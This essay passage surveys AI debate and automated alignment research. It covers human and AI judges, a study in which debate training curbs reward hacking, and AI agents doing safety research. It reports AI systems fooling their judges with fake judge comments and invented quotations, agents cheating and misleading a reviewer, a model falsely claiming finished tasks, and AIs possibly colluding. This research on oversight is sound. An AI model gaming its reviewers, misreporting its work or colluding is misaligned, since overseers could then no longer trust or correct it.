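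In a debate, two AIs answer a question, such as where you should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. If you can't decide, the first points out a flaw in the other's answer, perhaps that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that you can pay for a faster service and get one in two weeks. When neither has anything useful to add, you read the exchange and choose the winner.

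Training rewards the AI that wins a debate and penalizes the one that loses. After many debates, both AIs learn to make whatever arguments win. Researchers hope that honest arguments will win, because an AI that lies has to defend the lie against an equally capable opponent that is rewarded for exposing it.

You don't need to hear every argument for and against Bali. The first AI could have complained about the heat instead, but if it is good at debating, it chose the objection most likely to succeed. If that objection fails, the others would probably have failed too.

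Debate can also reduce a large question to a small one that the judge can check. Irving and Askell describe a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which it is. The honest player points to a long, floppy ear. The liar says that part of it is a cat's pointed ear. The honest player replies that part of the cat's head would then be in a particular place, where there is only brick. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge can look at. In informal games, the honest player usually won.

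Debates about more realistic subjects are harder to judge. In an informal debate about computer science, a judge with no training in the subject believed the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater didn't notice the mistake. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may amplify whatever ability the judge already has. A judge who corrects a bias when someone points it out would reach better answers, while one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would teach the AIs to confirm it. They compare good judges to the amateur "superforecasters" who predict world events better than many professionals, and hope that researchers can find or train people to judge debates equally well.

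### When people judge

The newest experiment with human judges is encouraging, though the judges still made many mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects. Participants chose between two statements, one of them false. In one case, they had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported early research. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

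Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Others got a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true.

| Source of the answer | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People with a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
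| People who read a debate, asked afterwards about a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Groups who read a debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the changes in the second and fourth rows are too large to attribute to chance. Part of the 16-point gain in the second row may reflect a low starting point, since people began below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. After the debate, they were about 9 points more accurate than people with a single adviser, but more than two in five were still wrong.

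Voting helped, while discussion after the debate added nothing. This makes sense if the judges make different mistakes. If each of seven judges independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right 71 per cent of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right just 29 per cent of the time. People who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for everyone, so a company could send the less certain cases to more judges.

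Companies will want AI judges because people are slow and expensive, but debate helped AI judges much less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Gemma-3-4B's, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss what they had read. A copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18 per cent of the time. Panels made up of different models did better.

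The debaters in this experiment had not trained against these judges. Irving and Askell had warned that honesty might win among beginners but lose once a debater had learned to lie well.

### When the debaters learn to win

Google DeepMind has tested debate with trained debaters, although with an AI as the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker model that judged whether each answer was correct. In the ordinary version, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge itself. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it was doing this about 90 per cent of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

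In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. Accuracy reached 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic, and didn't fall as training continued. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed almost half the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because on a problem without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training before accuracy fell.

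The critic learned to fool the judge too. With no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Telling it to be an honest critic made no difference, because the reward for winning outweighed the instruction. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

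A word limit may protect human judges as well, because AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seemed to come from how much it could write. But it would also prevent an honest critic from fully explaining some errors, since those explanations take more than 150 words.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped AI judges with programming and logic problems only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. Both conditions held in three of the five pairs of models tested, and in those pairs the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, debate didn't help, and the judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic to summarise. The rule is plausible, but five pairs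 are too few to establish it. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, so judges may not need the rest of the debate.

A superintelligent critic would easily meet the first condition, but the second would become harder to meet as the arguments went further beyond the judge's understanding. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which debate succeeded more often than three other oversight methods, but all four succeeded less often as the AI became more capable relative to its overseer. They also cite theoretical versions of debate designed so that a liar gains nothing from having vastly more computing power than an honest opponent. These designs would remove one advantage of a dishonest superintelligence, but they wouldn't make a human judge better at checking facts.

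Debate also depends on the two AIs opposing each other. The essay on persuasive AI warns that even AIs with different goals might cooperate to deceive us, or that neither might be able to notice the other's lies. Rewarding the winner gives them a reason to compete during training, but an AI with its own plans might care more about something else.

### Letting AI do the research

If alignment research is too slow, AI could do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave alignment research to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team of five agents worked on one of ten known problems, such as flattery, deception or obeying disguised harmful requests. An agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about half an hour and checked its score. It repeated this cycle for up to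 48 hours.

The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents hadn't seen. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. These people covered seven of the problems, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

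The contest was unequal because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each problem. If you roll a die 150 times and report only the highest number, you will probably report a six. But much of the agents' value is that they can easily make 150 attempts.

In an early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an alignment test, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is promising for AIs that supervise their immediate successors, but it is weak evidence about supervising a superintelligence, because the two models were almost equally capable.

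The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposal. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed which attempts counted as cheating, but the agents ran on the same model, so it may have shared their blind spots.

Chen and colleagues chose problems that researchers can already measure, and they don't claim that their results apply to problems researchers can't yet measure. Bowkis and colleagues think automated research could go badly wrong on those other problems, even if the AIs aren't trying to sabotage it. They worry that AIs will produce convincing evidence that the next model is safe when it isn't.

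Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than those in human research, because training removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some AI mistakes may also be unlike any that people make. For example, an AI writing a test might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model taking it that it is being tested. Current models already misreport their work. In one test that Bowkis and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task 29 per cent of the time.

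Even accurate research could mislead us if we combined its results badly. Suppose that each of three safety tests would miss a misaligned AI 10 per cent of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times. If copies of one AI designed all three and made the same false assumption, they might all miss it once in ten times. A reviewer who assumed independence would then underestimate the chance of a miss by a factor of 100, even though the 10 per cent figure for each test was correct.

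The risk of a mistake accumulates if each AI helps to certify the next. If every assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 per cent. We might not be able to recover from a mistake after releasing a misaligned superintelligence, whereas most sciences do recover from theirs. Physicists, for example, believed for decades in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light, and gave it up without anyone coming to harm.

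John Wentworth, whose argument the low-competence essay summarises, thinks flawed alignment research is a more likely route to disaster than a scheming AI. In his scenario, early AIs produce alignment research that looks good, people can't tell that it is wrong, and they use it to build a superintelligence they can't control. The superintelligence would defeat us, but only after we had misjudged the evidence that it was safe, so both readings would be partly right.

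Researchers could begin to measure human reviewers' weakness now by hiding known errors in AI-written safety research and counting how many the reviewers find. They would learn which reviewers to trust and whether debate helps them find more errors. The test would still overestimate reviewers' ability, because people can plant only the kinds of error they can think of.
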